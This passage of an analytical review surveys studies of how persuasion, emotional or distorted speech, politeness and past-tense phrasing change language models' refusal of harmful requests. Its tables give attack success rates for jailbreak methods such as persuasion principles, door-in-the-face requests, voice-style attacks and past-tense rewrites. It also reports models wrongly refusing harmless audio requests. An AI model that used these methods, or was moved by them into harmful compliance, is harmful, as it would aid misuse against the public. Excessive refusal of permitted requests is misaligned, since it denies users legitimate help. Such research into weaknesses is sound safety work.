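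Compliance averaged 33.3% with the control prompts and 72.0% with the persuasive ones. The team then ran a larger study on newer models, reported in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). It covered 126,000 conversations about six regulated substances with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reasoned before answering. The table shows compliance in percent, with the control first and the persuasive prompt second.

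| Principle | Insult, 2025 | Lidocaine, 2025 | Six substances, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9 → 72.4 | 4.7 → 95.2 | 25 → 35 |
| Commitment | 18.8 → 100 | 0.7 → 100 | 47 → 83 |
| Liking | 28.3 → 49.6 | 99.9 → 99.6 | 19 → 26 |
| Reciprocity | 12.2 → 22.5 | 85.4 → 92.3 | 24 → 31 |
| Scarcity | 13.2 → 85.1 | 47.9 → 77.0 | 54 → 63 |
| Social proof | 90.4 → 95.8 | 1.0 → 17.5 | 57 → 76 |
| Unity | 2.1 → 46.5 | 29.6 → 54.2 | 23 → 45 |
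| All | 28.1 → 67.4 | 38.5 → 76.5 | 35.3 → 51.3 |

The one null result in the 2025 study was for praise (liking) with the lidocaine request, where the control already succeeded 99.9% of the time, leaving almost no room for an increase. The seven lidocaine controls all asked for the same information without the persuasive element, yet compliance with them ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%, so the neutral wording around the request mattered at least as much as the persuasion principles did.

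Repeating standard wordings 1,000 times measures their effect very precisely, but it doesn't show much about other ways of expressing the same principle, so Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles. When they added three more insults and two more drugs, the average effect fell to 28 points. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion increased compliance in only about half of the conversations. In the rest, compliance was already close to its maximum or minimum.

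The 2026 study is stronger evidence that the effect is general, because compliance rose for all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. Praise and favours had the smallest effects, 7 points each. The models' written reasoning sometimes described the flattery as an attempt to win them over. Commitment had the largest effect, but its prompts changed more than the wording of the request, because the model answered an easier question about a related substance before the conversation moved on to the target.

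### Asking for less after a refusal

Commitment starts with a small request and moves to a larger one. In the door-in-the-face technique, the persuader instead makes a large request, gets a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. In the original 1975 experiment with people, this raised agreement from 16.7% to 50.0%. Zeng and colleagues included the technique in their taxonomy, but they used it only to paraphrase a single message, with no actual refusal, and it ranked near the bottom.

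*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested the full sequence on nine commercial models in August 2026. The main experiment used 60 questions, each asking the model to name, as a matter of opinion, one real institution as the worst offender of some kind. The larger request asked for a ranking of every such institution, a declaration that the ranking was objectively correct, and an insult to anyone who disagreed.

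After refusing a larger request, some models complied with the smaller one more often and others less often. Anthropic's Opus 5 answered the smaller request 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger one, compared with 29.3% when asked directly. Compliance rose by 14 to 26 points on three other Anthropic models. It fell by 16 points on both Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 sol, and by 23 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change.

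The choice of control mattered a lot here too. Compliance with the target question was lower on all nine models, by about 18 points on average, when they answered a harmless factual question first. If Jordan had used that condition as the baseline instead of the direct question, the conclusion would have changed for five of the nine models.

In a second test, six models received requests from public benchmarks that they had sometimes refused. Compliance did not rise significantly for any model, and for Opus 5 it fell by 13.3 points. The requests came from collections of harmless and controversial prompts, not from the clearly harmful ones. The technique has therefore not been shown to work as a jailbreak.

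Most of the benchmark requests asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Jordan rewrote 265 of them to ask for an explanation of the same topic, and the models then answered 263 of them every time. The rewriting changed what the user would receive as well as the wording, and it removed refusal much more reliably than retreating from a larger request did.

### Why the success rates differ so widely

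The 92% from the taxonomy study and the 4.9% from PrompTrend need not conflict, because they measure different things. The first is the share of requests that succeeded within 400 attempts, and the second is the share of single attempts that succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 4.9% chance of success, 50 attempts would produce at least one success 92% of the time.

PrompTrend seems to report both kinds of success rate. Its overall rate is 2.0% across 199,368 runs, but an analysis of 22,152 tests gives 11.3% for prompts rated low-risk and 16.9% for those rated moderate. Since 22,152 is exactly a ninth of 199,368, the second analysis probably counts a prompt as successful if any of the nine models complied.

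The number of attempts can change which method appears more effective. On Llama 2, Zeng and colleagues reported attack success rates of 68% for persuasion and 30% for PAIR, while Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam reported 31% for persuasion and 68% for PAIR. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam tested only one persuasion technique, logical appeal, whereas Zeng and colleagues allowed three passes through all 40.

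Definitions of success also differ. Gasmi and colleagues put partial compliance and ambiguous replies in a "neutral" category, which held 44.9% of all responses. If only a tenth of those gave some real help, counting them as successes would more than triple the overall success rate. The fingerprint study may have the opposite problem, counting responses with little information as successes. On Llama 3, persuasion succeeded for 45.8% of requests, but responses to persuasive prompts averaged only 0.08 for informative content on a scale from 0 to 1.

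The results also depend on which requests are tested. For the 2026 study, Meincke and colleagues selected substances that the models neither always refused nor always explained. This makes an effect easier to detect, but the 16-point average cannot be applied to requests that models refuse almost every time. Requests about an insult, an anaesthetic and a bomb also differ in how much harm an answer could do, and a model may reasonably need less persuasion to give an insult than to help with a bomb.

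### Is an emotional story only surface form?

In the stop-sign example, the account of a bad day changes only the surface form of the request. Other stories are relevant to the request because they include details about who is asking and why. Zeng and colleagues point out that police officers may need detailed information about drug smuggling to prevent it, while a criminal could use the same information to commit a crime.

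Many of the "emotional" prompts in these experiments contain a reason of this kind. The taxonomy paper illustrates emotional appeal with a request about explosives in which the user first mentions families destroyed by bombs, then claims to want to help develop ways to detect and disarm bombs. Only the first part is purely emotional, so if a model complies, the claimed purpose may have influenced it more than the emotion did.

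A chatbot usually cannot check a user's story, so its reply has to suit everyone who might plausibly send the same message. The story is a fair reason to help when most people who tell it are honest and a wrong decision would do little damage. This may be true when someone describes a relative's symptoms and asks about a medicine. No unverifiable story justifies giving out instructions for a bomb, since a liar can tell it as easily as an honest person. A chatbot that gives them out has failed to refuse, whether the story changed the meaning of the request or only its tone.

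In one of the defences that Zeng and colleagues tested, a fine-tuned model reduced each persuasive prompt to its core request before the target model saw it. The attack success rate against GPT-4 fell from 92% to 2%, so GPT-4 would evidently refuse most of these requests without the persuasion. But this kind of summary also removes honest reasons for a request, and GPT-4's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, dropped from 8.97 to 6.65.

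EmoAgent offers the best evidence that emotional style can have an effect beyond that of an excuse, because the comparison version already contained the excuse. In the *EmoRSS* experiment, a statement of distress unrelated to the request had almost no effect on harmful compliance. Emotion may work mainly by making an excuse more convincing, but the two experiments used different models, and Xun and colleagues did not test their emotional styles without the excuse. Emotion and excuse are also hard to separate in written prompts, because the words that express a feeling often imply a reason for it. Speech allows a cleaner test because a voice can sound sad or angry while the words stay the same.

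## The same words in a different voice

An audio-language model takes recorded speech as input. Its encoder turns the sound into numbers the language model can process, and these can carry the speaker's emotion, age, sex and accent as well as the words. Older voice assistants first transcribe the speech and pass only the words to a language model, so the model doesn't receive the speaker's tone.

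Researchers can change the tone of a request without changing its wording by having speech-synthesis software read it aloud in several voices. They then compare the replies. Because the words are the same, any consistent change in refusal must come from the sound. The measured effects range from almost nothing to a rise of 36 percentage points, sometimes on the same model.

### Changing the words and the voice together

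In *StyleBreak*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined seven emotions (including neutral), five age groups and two sexes to make 70 speaking styles. GPT-4 first rewrote each AdvBench request in the chosen emotion, adding interjections and hesitations. CosyVoice2, a speech synthesiser that can imitate a reference recording, then read the rewrite in a matching voice. The researchers trained a small neural network on 200 requests to choose which style to try for each new request. They tested the attack on four open models with 50 other requests, making three attempts at each request.

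The full attack changes both the words and the voice, so its overall success rate does not show what the voice contributes. To find out, Li and colleagues added the components one at a time. The table shows attack success rates in percent, with the average across the four models in the last column.

| Version | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MERaLiON | Ultravox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
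| Text, plain | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Text, emotional rewrite | 8.9 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| Speech, plain | 10.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Speech, emotional rewrite | 15.3 | 7.0 | 20.5 | 5.4 | 12.1 |
| Rewrite in varied voices | 17.2 | 9.6 | 35.1 | 14.8 | 19.2 |
| Rewrite and voice chosen by the network | 30.5 | 22.2 | 37.8 | 16.9 | 26.9 |

For spoken requests, the average rose from 4.5% to 26.9%. About a third of that rise came from rewriting the text, a third from varying the voice and a third from the network's choices. The last third combines the effects of wording and voice, because the network chose the emotion for both. Varying the voice added two or three percentage points on the two Qwen models, but 9 on Ultravox and 15 on MERaLiON.

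The rise on Ultravox may reflect little real help with harmful requests. When the voices varied, the main classifier counted almost three times as many successes, but a separate check based on Llama Guard flagged a smaller share of replies as breaking a safety policy (3.3%, down from 5.2%). Li and colleagues noticed that Ultravox often agreed to help and then gave no harmful content.

They also kept the original words and changed only the voice. Emotional voices raised the success rate by 9.1 points on average. The rate was 13.3 points higher for elderly voices than for children's voices, and 8.3 points higher for male voices than for female ones.

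Repeating the same plain recording did not raise its success rate, so extra attempts alone do not explain the gains. However, changing the voice also made the attempts more varied, and the Best-of-N experiments showed that even meaningless variation can help an attacker. Several neutral voices would have made a stronger control.

The full attack still worked with a second speech synthesiser. Adding it to existing attacks raised their success on GPT-4o by 2.1 to 9.5 points, depending on the attack. Neither test separated the effect of the voice from that of the wording.

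### Six emotions and three intensities

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, kept the wording fixed. They had CosyVoice 2 read all 520 AdvBench requests in a neutral voice and in angry, disgusted, fearful, happy and sad voices. Each of the five emotions came in low, medium and high intensity, for a total of 8,320 recordings. At least three people checked each recording, and the researchers remade it unless all the checkers agreed on its emotion and intensity.

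The table shows the percentage of replies that GPT-4o judged to have both followed the request and given harmful information. The fourth column shows the average for the five emotions, and the last shows the emotion with the highest rate.

| Model | Text | Neutral voice | Emotional voices | Highest emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 (sad) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 (sad) |
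| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 (fearful) |
| SALMONN 7B | 23.7 | 34.2 | 26.9 | 32.2 (happy) |
| SALMONN 13B | 48.5 | 72.9 | 73.7 | 81.0 (disgusted) |
| Typhoon-audio | 45.2 | 64.0 | 69.0 | 71.8 (angry) |
| SpeechGPT | 19.0 | 17.5 | 14.6 | 16.4 (sad) |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 8.0 (angry) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.1 (disgusted, happy) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.4 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 (disgusted) |

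Feng and colleagues stress how much the results varied between emotions, and no single emotion was the most dangerous for every model. But averaged across the ten models, emotional and neutral speech both drew harmful answers to about 20% of requests. Emotional speech raised the rate slightly on most models and lowered it on SALMONN 7B and SpeechGPT.

Most differences were also small on the models that usually refuse. MiniCPM-o 2.6 was the clear exception, giving harmful answers to 3.3% of neutral requests and 16.9% of intensely angry ones. On some models, switching from text to a neutral voice had a larger effect than any emotion did, raising the rate of harmful answers by 24 percentage points on SALMONN 13B and 19 on Typhoon-audio.

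The paper also concludes, on thin evidence, that medium intensity is often the riskiest. The researchers compared intensities only for each model's worst emotion, and medium was the riskiest on five of the ten models. On DeSTA2.5-Audio, it led low intensity by one request, seven to six. The results do show that stronger emotion does not reliably make a model more compliant.

### Panic, whispering and fast speech

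A separate group, Qian and Li (2026), later found a much larger effect in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*. They had a commercial speech synthesiser read 100 harmful requests in six ways: neutral, panicked, angry, fast, whispered and commanding. The first five used the same synthetic speaker, but the commanding version needed a different, male voice. After quality checks, 95 requests remained.

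With one attempt per recording, Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to this many of the 95 requests:

| Delivery | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 | 4.2% |
| Panicked | 38 | 40.0% |
| Angry | 35 | 36.8% |
| Fast | 32 | 33.7% |
| Commanding | 29 | 30.5% |
| Whispered | 28 | 29.5% |
| Any of the six | 44 | 46.3% |

These are like-for-like comparisons, so the number of attempts cannot explain the gap between neutral and panicked speech. Emotion may not explain it either, because fast and whispered speech are not emotions and worked nearly as well as panic and anger. Their pace also differed from neutral speech in opposite directions, since the whispered version was slower than normal. All five successful deliveries sound unlike ordinary speech.

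The six deliveries largely succeeded on the same requests. If they had worked independently, at least one would have succeeded on about 88% of requests, but the actual figure was 46%. Some requests seem to be so close to the boundary of refusal that almost any unusual delivery gets the model to comply.

Qian and Li also compared emotional wording with emotional delivery. Emotional wording in a flat voice succeeded on 11 requests, neutral wording in the varied voices on 44, and emotional wording with emotional delivery on 48. A request counted toward the 44 if any of its six recordings succeeded, but the panicked voice alone succeeded on 38, so the voice clearly mattered more than the wording on this model.

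The evidence from other models and from real voices is weaker. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to at least one of the six versions for 15 of the 95 requests (about 16%), compared with about 2% for a single neutral recording. In a test with human speech, three people each recorded 20 requests in a panicked voice, and 25 of the 60 recordings got a harmful answer. The paper gives no rate for the same people speaking neutrally.

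Other results for Qwen2-Audio conflict with these. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of fearful requests and 1.2% of angry ones, no more than for a neutral voice. In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) edited recordings of 2,497 openly harmful questions in 20 ways. On Qwen2-Audio, adding a scream lowered the attack success rate from 16.8% to 13.1%, and playing the speech at 1.5 times its normal speed raised it by only 1.1 points. The studies used different requests, synthesisers and judges, and any of these could explain the conflicting results. The 36-point rise may therefore not be typical even of this model.

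Cheng and colleagues also show that the way successes are counted can make harmless edits look dangerous. Most single edits lowered the attack success rate on Qwen2-Audio, but an attacker who could try many combinations of edits raised it from 13.3% to 48.8% on a smaller set of questions.

### Is unusual speech simply harder to understand?

A model cannot refuse a harmful request if it fails to recognise the words that make it harmful. Emotional, accented or synthetic speech might therefore weaken refusal because the words are less clear, even if the emotion itself has no effect. If the model misunderstands the request completely, it should give fewer harmful answers, since it would not know what to provide. It could give more if it recognises the topic but misses the signs of harmful intent.

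Neither Li and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues tested this. Human checkers confirmed that the speech in the emotion study's recordings matched the text, but a recording that is clear to a person may not be clear to a model. Qian and Li went a little further and removed three requests because the transcripts of their recordings had error rates of 5% or more, though they acknowledge that smaller differences in recognition may remain.

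In the emotion study, SALMONN 7B seems to have misunderstood more requests when the voice was angry. When the voice changed from neutral to angry, the share of its replies without a refusal phrase rose from 82.7% to 91.3%, but the share with harmful content fell from 34.2% to 22.3%. This could happen if the model recognised fewer of the requests.

Stronger evidence comes from distorted recordings. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, added echo, a whisper effect and three kinds of reverberation to spoken AdvBench requests. They measured how many words a speech recogniser, Whisper, got wrong, and how often five audio-language models gave replies that Llama Guard 3 labelled unsafe. The results for English were:

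| Distortion | Words wrong | Rise in unsafe replies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper effect | 9.2% | 0.1 |
| Echo | 9.3% | 0.5 |
| Guitar-like reverberation | 16.2% | 15.6 |
| Room reverberation | 37.7% | 23.6 |
| Railway reverberation | 47.6% | 26.4 |

The harder the English speech was to transcribe, the more unsafe replies it got, even though none of the distortions expressed an emotion. This relationship is weaker across all six languages tested, where the guitar-like reverberation caused fewer transcription errors than the room reverberation but a larger rise in unsafe replies. A reply that Llama Guard labeled unsafe also may not have answered the original request.

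The results for accents fit the same explanation. Voices built for accented English, such as Kenyan or Australian, had an average success rate of 2.5%. Voices built for another language but made to read English, which Roh and colleagues call synthetic accents, reached 11.4%. Synthetic accents are probably harder to recognise, so the difference may have little to do with where the speaker seems to come from.

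Noise also had as much effect as emotion in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. On SALMONN 13B, a scream raised the success rate by 20.7 points, crowd noise by 27.6, and doubling the volume by 16.1.

Poor recognition is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested speech that switched between languages and included matched harmless requests as a control. Switching languages made the harmless requests harder to follow. The share that models answered fell from 70.9% to 55.7%, and off-topic or confused replies rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. If misunderstanding only produced replies of that kind, harmful answers should have become rarer too, but they rose from 16.4% to 20.9%, counting only answers with harmful content on the requested topic. Models may still have partly misunderstood some requests, and the experiment did not vary emotion.

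A direct test would have each model repeat the request after hearing it in each voice, then compare refusals only for the requests it repeated correctly. It would also include harmless requests in the same voices.

It is also unclear how well these models detect emotion. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) describes several studies in which audio models judged a speaker's emotion mainly from the words, even when told to use only the voice. This makes it less likely that a panicked voice reduces refusals because the model recognises an emergency. The sound can still influence a reply even if the model can't name the emotion. Qian and Li found that Qwen2-Audio's activations along the refusal direction averaged +0.42 for neutral speech and −0.31 for panicked speech. The same shift could occur if the model failed to recognise a harmful word.

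### Harmless requests and children's voices

A speaker's voice can also change how often a model refuses harmless requests. In *AOR-Bench*, Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026) paired speech that sounds harmful with background sounds that make it innocent, such as game or kitchen noise. Gemini 2.5 wrongly refused 65.8% of these requests in a neutral voice, 67.3% in a fearful one and 68.5% in a happy one. On Qwen3-Omni, both emotions reduced wrong refusals by four or five percentage points. Qwen3-Omni also refused 49.8% of requests in male voices and 41.8% in female voices. In the *StyleBreak* experiments, however, male voices obtained more harmful answers. These tests used different models and requests, but together they give little support to a general rule that models comply more with male voices.

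A model should sometimes respond differently to the same words in a different voice. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) includes requests that are suitable for an adult but not for a child, and changes the voice while keeping the words the same. When the speaker sounds like a child, the desired response is to direct them to an adult.

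## Polite, rude and indirect requests

In the main experiment on politeness and harmful requests, older OpenAI models wrote disinformation somewhat more often when asked politely and, in many cases, much less often when asked rudely. However, the prompts differed in more than politeness, and later studies give little reason to think that politeness alone makes models less likely to refuse.

### What politeness means

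Linguists often use Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's 1978 theory, which treats politeness as a way of protecting "face", a person's public self-image. Positive face is the wish for approval, and negative face is the wish to act without pressure from others. A request threatens the listener's negative face because it presses them to do something.

Speakers can handle this threat in several ways. Someone who wants a window closed can order the listener to close it ("bald on-record"). They can first compliment the listener or appeal to friendship, which Brown and Levinson call positive politeness. They can use negative politeness, softening the demand with deference, hedging, an apology or a question. They can also go "off-record" by remarking that the room is cold and letting the listener infer the request.

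Experiments on language models often use a single scale from rude to polite, which mixes courtesy words, flattery of the listener and indirect phrasing. Courtesy words such as "please" don't change the request itself. Indirect phrasing turns a command into a question, a hypothetical or a hint, and can change what the words literally ask for.

Politeness and indirectness are especially likely to be mixed together when a language model writes the test prompts. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) found that models rely heavily on negative politeness, which means trying not to impose on the listener, even where people prefer to build rapport. A model's polite prompts will therefore often also be indirect.

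### Polite requests for disinformation

In *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models*, Vinay, Spitale and colleagues (2025) tested four OpenAI models on topics such as vaccines, climate change and 5G. In each prompt, they described a character who likes to spread disinformation and asked for a social media post the character might write. They used polite, neutral and impolite versions of each request.

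The models produced 19,800 posts, or about 1,100 for each figure in the table below. Two of the researchers checked every post and disagreed on fewer than 1%. They counted a post as a success if it contained any false or misleading claim, even if the model added a warning. The two newer models also received a system message, a standing instruction that describes the model's role. One version described the model as a helpful assistant and the other as just an AI assistant. The table shows success rates in percent.

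| Model | Polite | Neutral | Impolite |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 78 | 67 | 59 |
| davinci-003 | 90 | 86 | 44 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, "AI assistant" | 94 | 77 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, "helpful assistant" | 96 | 96 | 94 |
| GPT-4, "AI assistant" | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| GPT-4, "helpful assistant" | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Rudeness had a much larger effect than politeness on two of the models. With the plainer system message, the polite wording raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's disinformation rate by 17 points, while the impolite wording lowered it by 49. For davinci-003, the changes were 4 and 42 points. GPT-4 wrote disinformation almost every time, and the differences between wordings were not statistically significant.

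The "helpful" system message almost removed the effect of tone on GPT-3.5 Turbo. It raised the rate for impolite requests from 28% to 94%, the same as the rate for polite requests under the other message. The word "helpful" may not have been the only difference between the two messages. The methods section quotes a generic line about a helpful assistant, but the results section describes an assistant that helps researchers combat disinformation, which would also give the model a legitimate reason to comply.

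The prompts make it hard to attribute the effect to politeness. Vinay and colleagues used only one wording for each tone, so the results may not hold for other polite or rude wordings. The polite version was also a question, and *Mood Matters* (2026) found that grammatical form can itself affect refusal. The impolite version expressed impatience but did not insult the model.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models under test, also wrote the polite and impolite versions. Vinay and colleagues asked it for a polite prompt that a chatbot would probably fulfil and an impolite one that the chatbot probably would not, so the two prompts were designed to differ in their chance of success as well as their tone.

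The success rate is also an imperfect measure of refusal because a model could fail by declining or by writing an accurate post, and the published rates do not separate the two.

### Newer models

These results come from models that are now several generations old. OpenAI had already retired both davinci models by March 2024, when an earlier version of the paper, *Emotional Manipulation Through Prompt Engineering Amplifies Disinformation Generation*, appeared. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models, although two later studies cover parts of it.

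*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) tested six public chatbots in November 2025 by asking them for health disinformation. Of the 90 prompts, 30 asked directly, 30 used a character and 30 used a fictional setting, but politeness did not vary. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced no disinformation. Gemini 3.0 Pro refused all 30 direct requests but complied with all 30 that used a character and 28 of the 30 that used a fictional setting.

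The older OpenAI models also received their requests through a character, so the ChatGPT result suggests that the high rates for GPT-4 no longer hold for its successors. The comparison is loose because Vinay and colleagues counted replies with a clear disclaimer as disinformation, and Modi and colleagues did not. The Gemini result shows that wording could still determine the outcome on a late-2025 model, although the difference in wording was not one of politeness.

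Kim (2026), in *Same Intent, Different Actions*, tested politeness more directly, in Korean, which marks respect and social rank through honorifics. Kim wrote 52 harmful requests and 52 related harmless ones, each in six forms, including neutral, honorific and indirect versions. Only a fixed opening phrase made a request polite or indirect; the wording of the base request stayed the same. Three Qwen3 models from Alibaba received each request three times, both as an ordinary chat and as an agent task in which the model could use simulated tools, for example to read files or post messages.

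In ordinary chat, an automatic check for phrases of compliance and refusal found no unsafe replies from any model to any form of request. When the models could use tools, the published rates imply that neutral, honorific and indirect requests each led to unsafe actions in 11 of 468 runs, or 2.4%. Between neutral and honorific wording, unsafe runs rose from zero to three on the smallest model but fell from eight to three on the largest.

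The smallest model may have appeared safe under neutral wording because it seldom managed to act on any request, not because it judged harm well. It completed only 11.5% of the harmless tasks when the wording was neutral, compared with 67.3% when it was honorific.

Urgent wording had a clearer effect, with unsafe actions in 49 of the 468 runs, but it also included an instruction to skip the usual checks. Kim then removed that instruction and compared the urgent wording with a neutral phrase of similar length. The urgent wording still led to a higher rate of unsafe actions on all three models, but the difference was not statistically significant. This makes it a little less likely that haste explains why the impatient prompts failed in the disinformation experiment, although the models, languages and tasks were very different.

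Another weakness of Kim's results is that the model's input in the harmful tool tests included a label naming the form of the request, so the label could have contributed to any difference.

Flattery has a small effect when researchers test it separately from courtesy. Praise added only 7 points in the 2026 experiment by Meincke and colleagues. Panda and Rai tested eleven tones on HarmBench, and polite and flattering requests both succeeded less often than plain ones.

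### Tone and accuracy on harmless questions

Many more studies have tested whether politeness improves a model's answers, with mixed results and mostly small effects. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 multiple-choice questions in very polite, neutral and very rude versions. Rude wording usually lowered accuracy slightly, but only 4 of the 54 comparisons by subject were statistically significant, and the largest difference was 3.2 percentage points. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, and chance alone would produce two or three significant results among 54.

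Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, tested seven tones, including flattery and threats, on 570 questions from 57 subjects. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the tones.

| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
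| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

Very polite wording scored within about two points of neutral wording on every model. Flattery and hostility produced the large changes, though not all in the same direction. Threats produced the best score on Gemini 2.5 Flash and the worst on GPT-5 nano. Flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score by ten points. The flattering prompts also contained courtesy words, so a study that treated flattery as extreme politeness would have reached the wrong conclusion about courtesy.

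Results from small sets of questions can also be unstable. In a 2025 experiment with 50 questions, Dobariya and Kumar found that GPT-4o scored 84.8% with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones. When they ran a 50-question test again in February 2026, it scored 82.6% with very rude prompts and 82.2% with very polite ones.

The effect of politeness also depends on the language. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, using categories based on Brown and Levinson's politeness theory. They automatically scored five models' replies on qualities such as coherence, clarity and readability. Averaged across the models, replies scored highest for plain commands in English, deferential requests in Hindi, and blunt or challenging requests in Spanish. Individual models often differed from these averages. In English, for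 example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest with friendly requests and Llama 3 with challenging ones.

### Why accuracy does not settle what happens to refusal

These small effects don't rule out that politeness changes refusal, because the questions were harmless and the models had no good reason to refuse them. Mehta and colleagues deliberately excluded requests for harmful content, and Cai and colleagues left the effect of tone on safety to future work.

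The scoring can also hide refusals. Cai and colleagues, like Dobariya and Kumar, told the models to reply with only the letter of the correct answer. Dobariya and Kumar scored models by the share of all questions they answered correctly, so a refusal would have counted as a wrong answer. They suggest that threats may have triggered safety behaviour in GPT-5 nano, which would explain its low score, but they did not test this.

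In principle, tone could also change a model's refusals without changing its factual answers. The correct answer to an anatomy question is the same whether the user is polite or rude, but whether to help with a risky request can depend on who is probably asking and why. A model may have learned in training to treat tone as evidence about that.

A change in wording that has a large effect on harmless tasks may have little effect on harmful ones. In Kim's experiment, honorific wording raised the smallest model's completion of harmless tasks by 56 percentage points but its rate of unsafe actions by only 2. The harmless and harmful tasks sometimes used different tools, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

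### Does a softer request ask for less?

A critic could object that a softened request asks for something milder, so a model that refuses the blunt version but answers the soft one may be responding correctly to a difference in meaning.

The objection barely applies to courtesy words, because adding "please" doesn't change the help requested. It also doesn't explain the disinformation results, because all three versions asked for the same kind of post and the researchers judged whether the post itself contained false or misleading claims.

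Results for indirect phrasing are harder to interpret because a hint leaves part of the request unstated, and a hypothetical question can often be answered in general terms. Some indirect questions in the five-form experiment lost their harmful intent, so some of the apparent successes of indirect wording could be reasonable answers to harmless questions. This probably does not explain most of them, because Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, graded answers to softened requests against the original requests and still found most of the answers harmful.

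## Past tense, conditionals and other grammatical forms

An indirect request often differs from a direct one in grammar, for example by being a question or a hypothetical instead of a command. In several experiments since 2024, models that refused a harmful command often answered the same request when it was rephrased as a question about the past or as a conditional. Phrasing a request as a command seems to make refusal more likely, but it doesn't cause refusal by itself.

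### Questions about the past

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one as a question about what people did in the past. They made 20 attempts per request at temperature 1, with a new rewrite each time, and counted a success if any attempt got a harmful answer. They also tested questions about the future.

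The table shows attack success rates in percent for seven of the ten models. GPT-4 judged the answers for the first three columns, and Llama-3 70B judged those for the last, under instructions that required specific details in the answer.

| Model | Direct | Past | Future | Past, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 | 47 |
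| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 | 65 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 45 | 50 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 | 50 |

Extra attempts explain only part of the effect. On GPT-4o, a single past-tense attempt succeeded for 57% of requests, compared with 1% for direct requests. Another 19 attempts raised the rate to 88%. The 12% of requests that never succeeded must have been much harder than the rest, because 20 independent attempts with a 57% chance each would have succeeded for practically every request.

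The rewrites almost always succeeded on most models for topics such as malware and fraud, but less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests on these last three topics contain more telltale words, which remain when the tense changes. The rewrites also tended to fail on very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event.

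Some of the successes may reflect a change in meaning, because rewording a command to write something as a question about how people wrote it changes the request from the text itself to a description. The o1 models, which reason before answering, often gave general information about writing an article instead of the article itself. The second judge's rates were 18 to 34 percentage points lower for the models in the table, but its 65% rate for GPT-4o is still far above the rate for direct requests.

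OpenAI's separate input filters had a similar weakness. They blocked 78% of direct requests to the o1 models and 27% of past-tense ones.

### Tense in models from late 2025

In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) repeated the comparison on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 60 requests about harms familiar in Nigeria, in English and Hausa, and sent each version to each model once. The models gave unsafe answers to 60.0% of direct requests, 84.4% of questions about the past and 42.8% of questions about the future. For English requests to GPT-5.1, the rates were 38.3%, 83.3% and 36.7%, in the same order.

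The past tense therefore still worked on models from late 2025, at least for fairly mild requests. The collection includes homemade guns, but also exam cheating, tax evasion and tampering with electricity meters, and the models answered most of the direct versions. A teacher might reasonably ask how students cheated five years ago. These results do not show that the same models would explain how to make a bomb.

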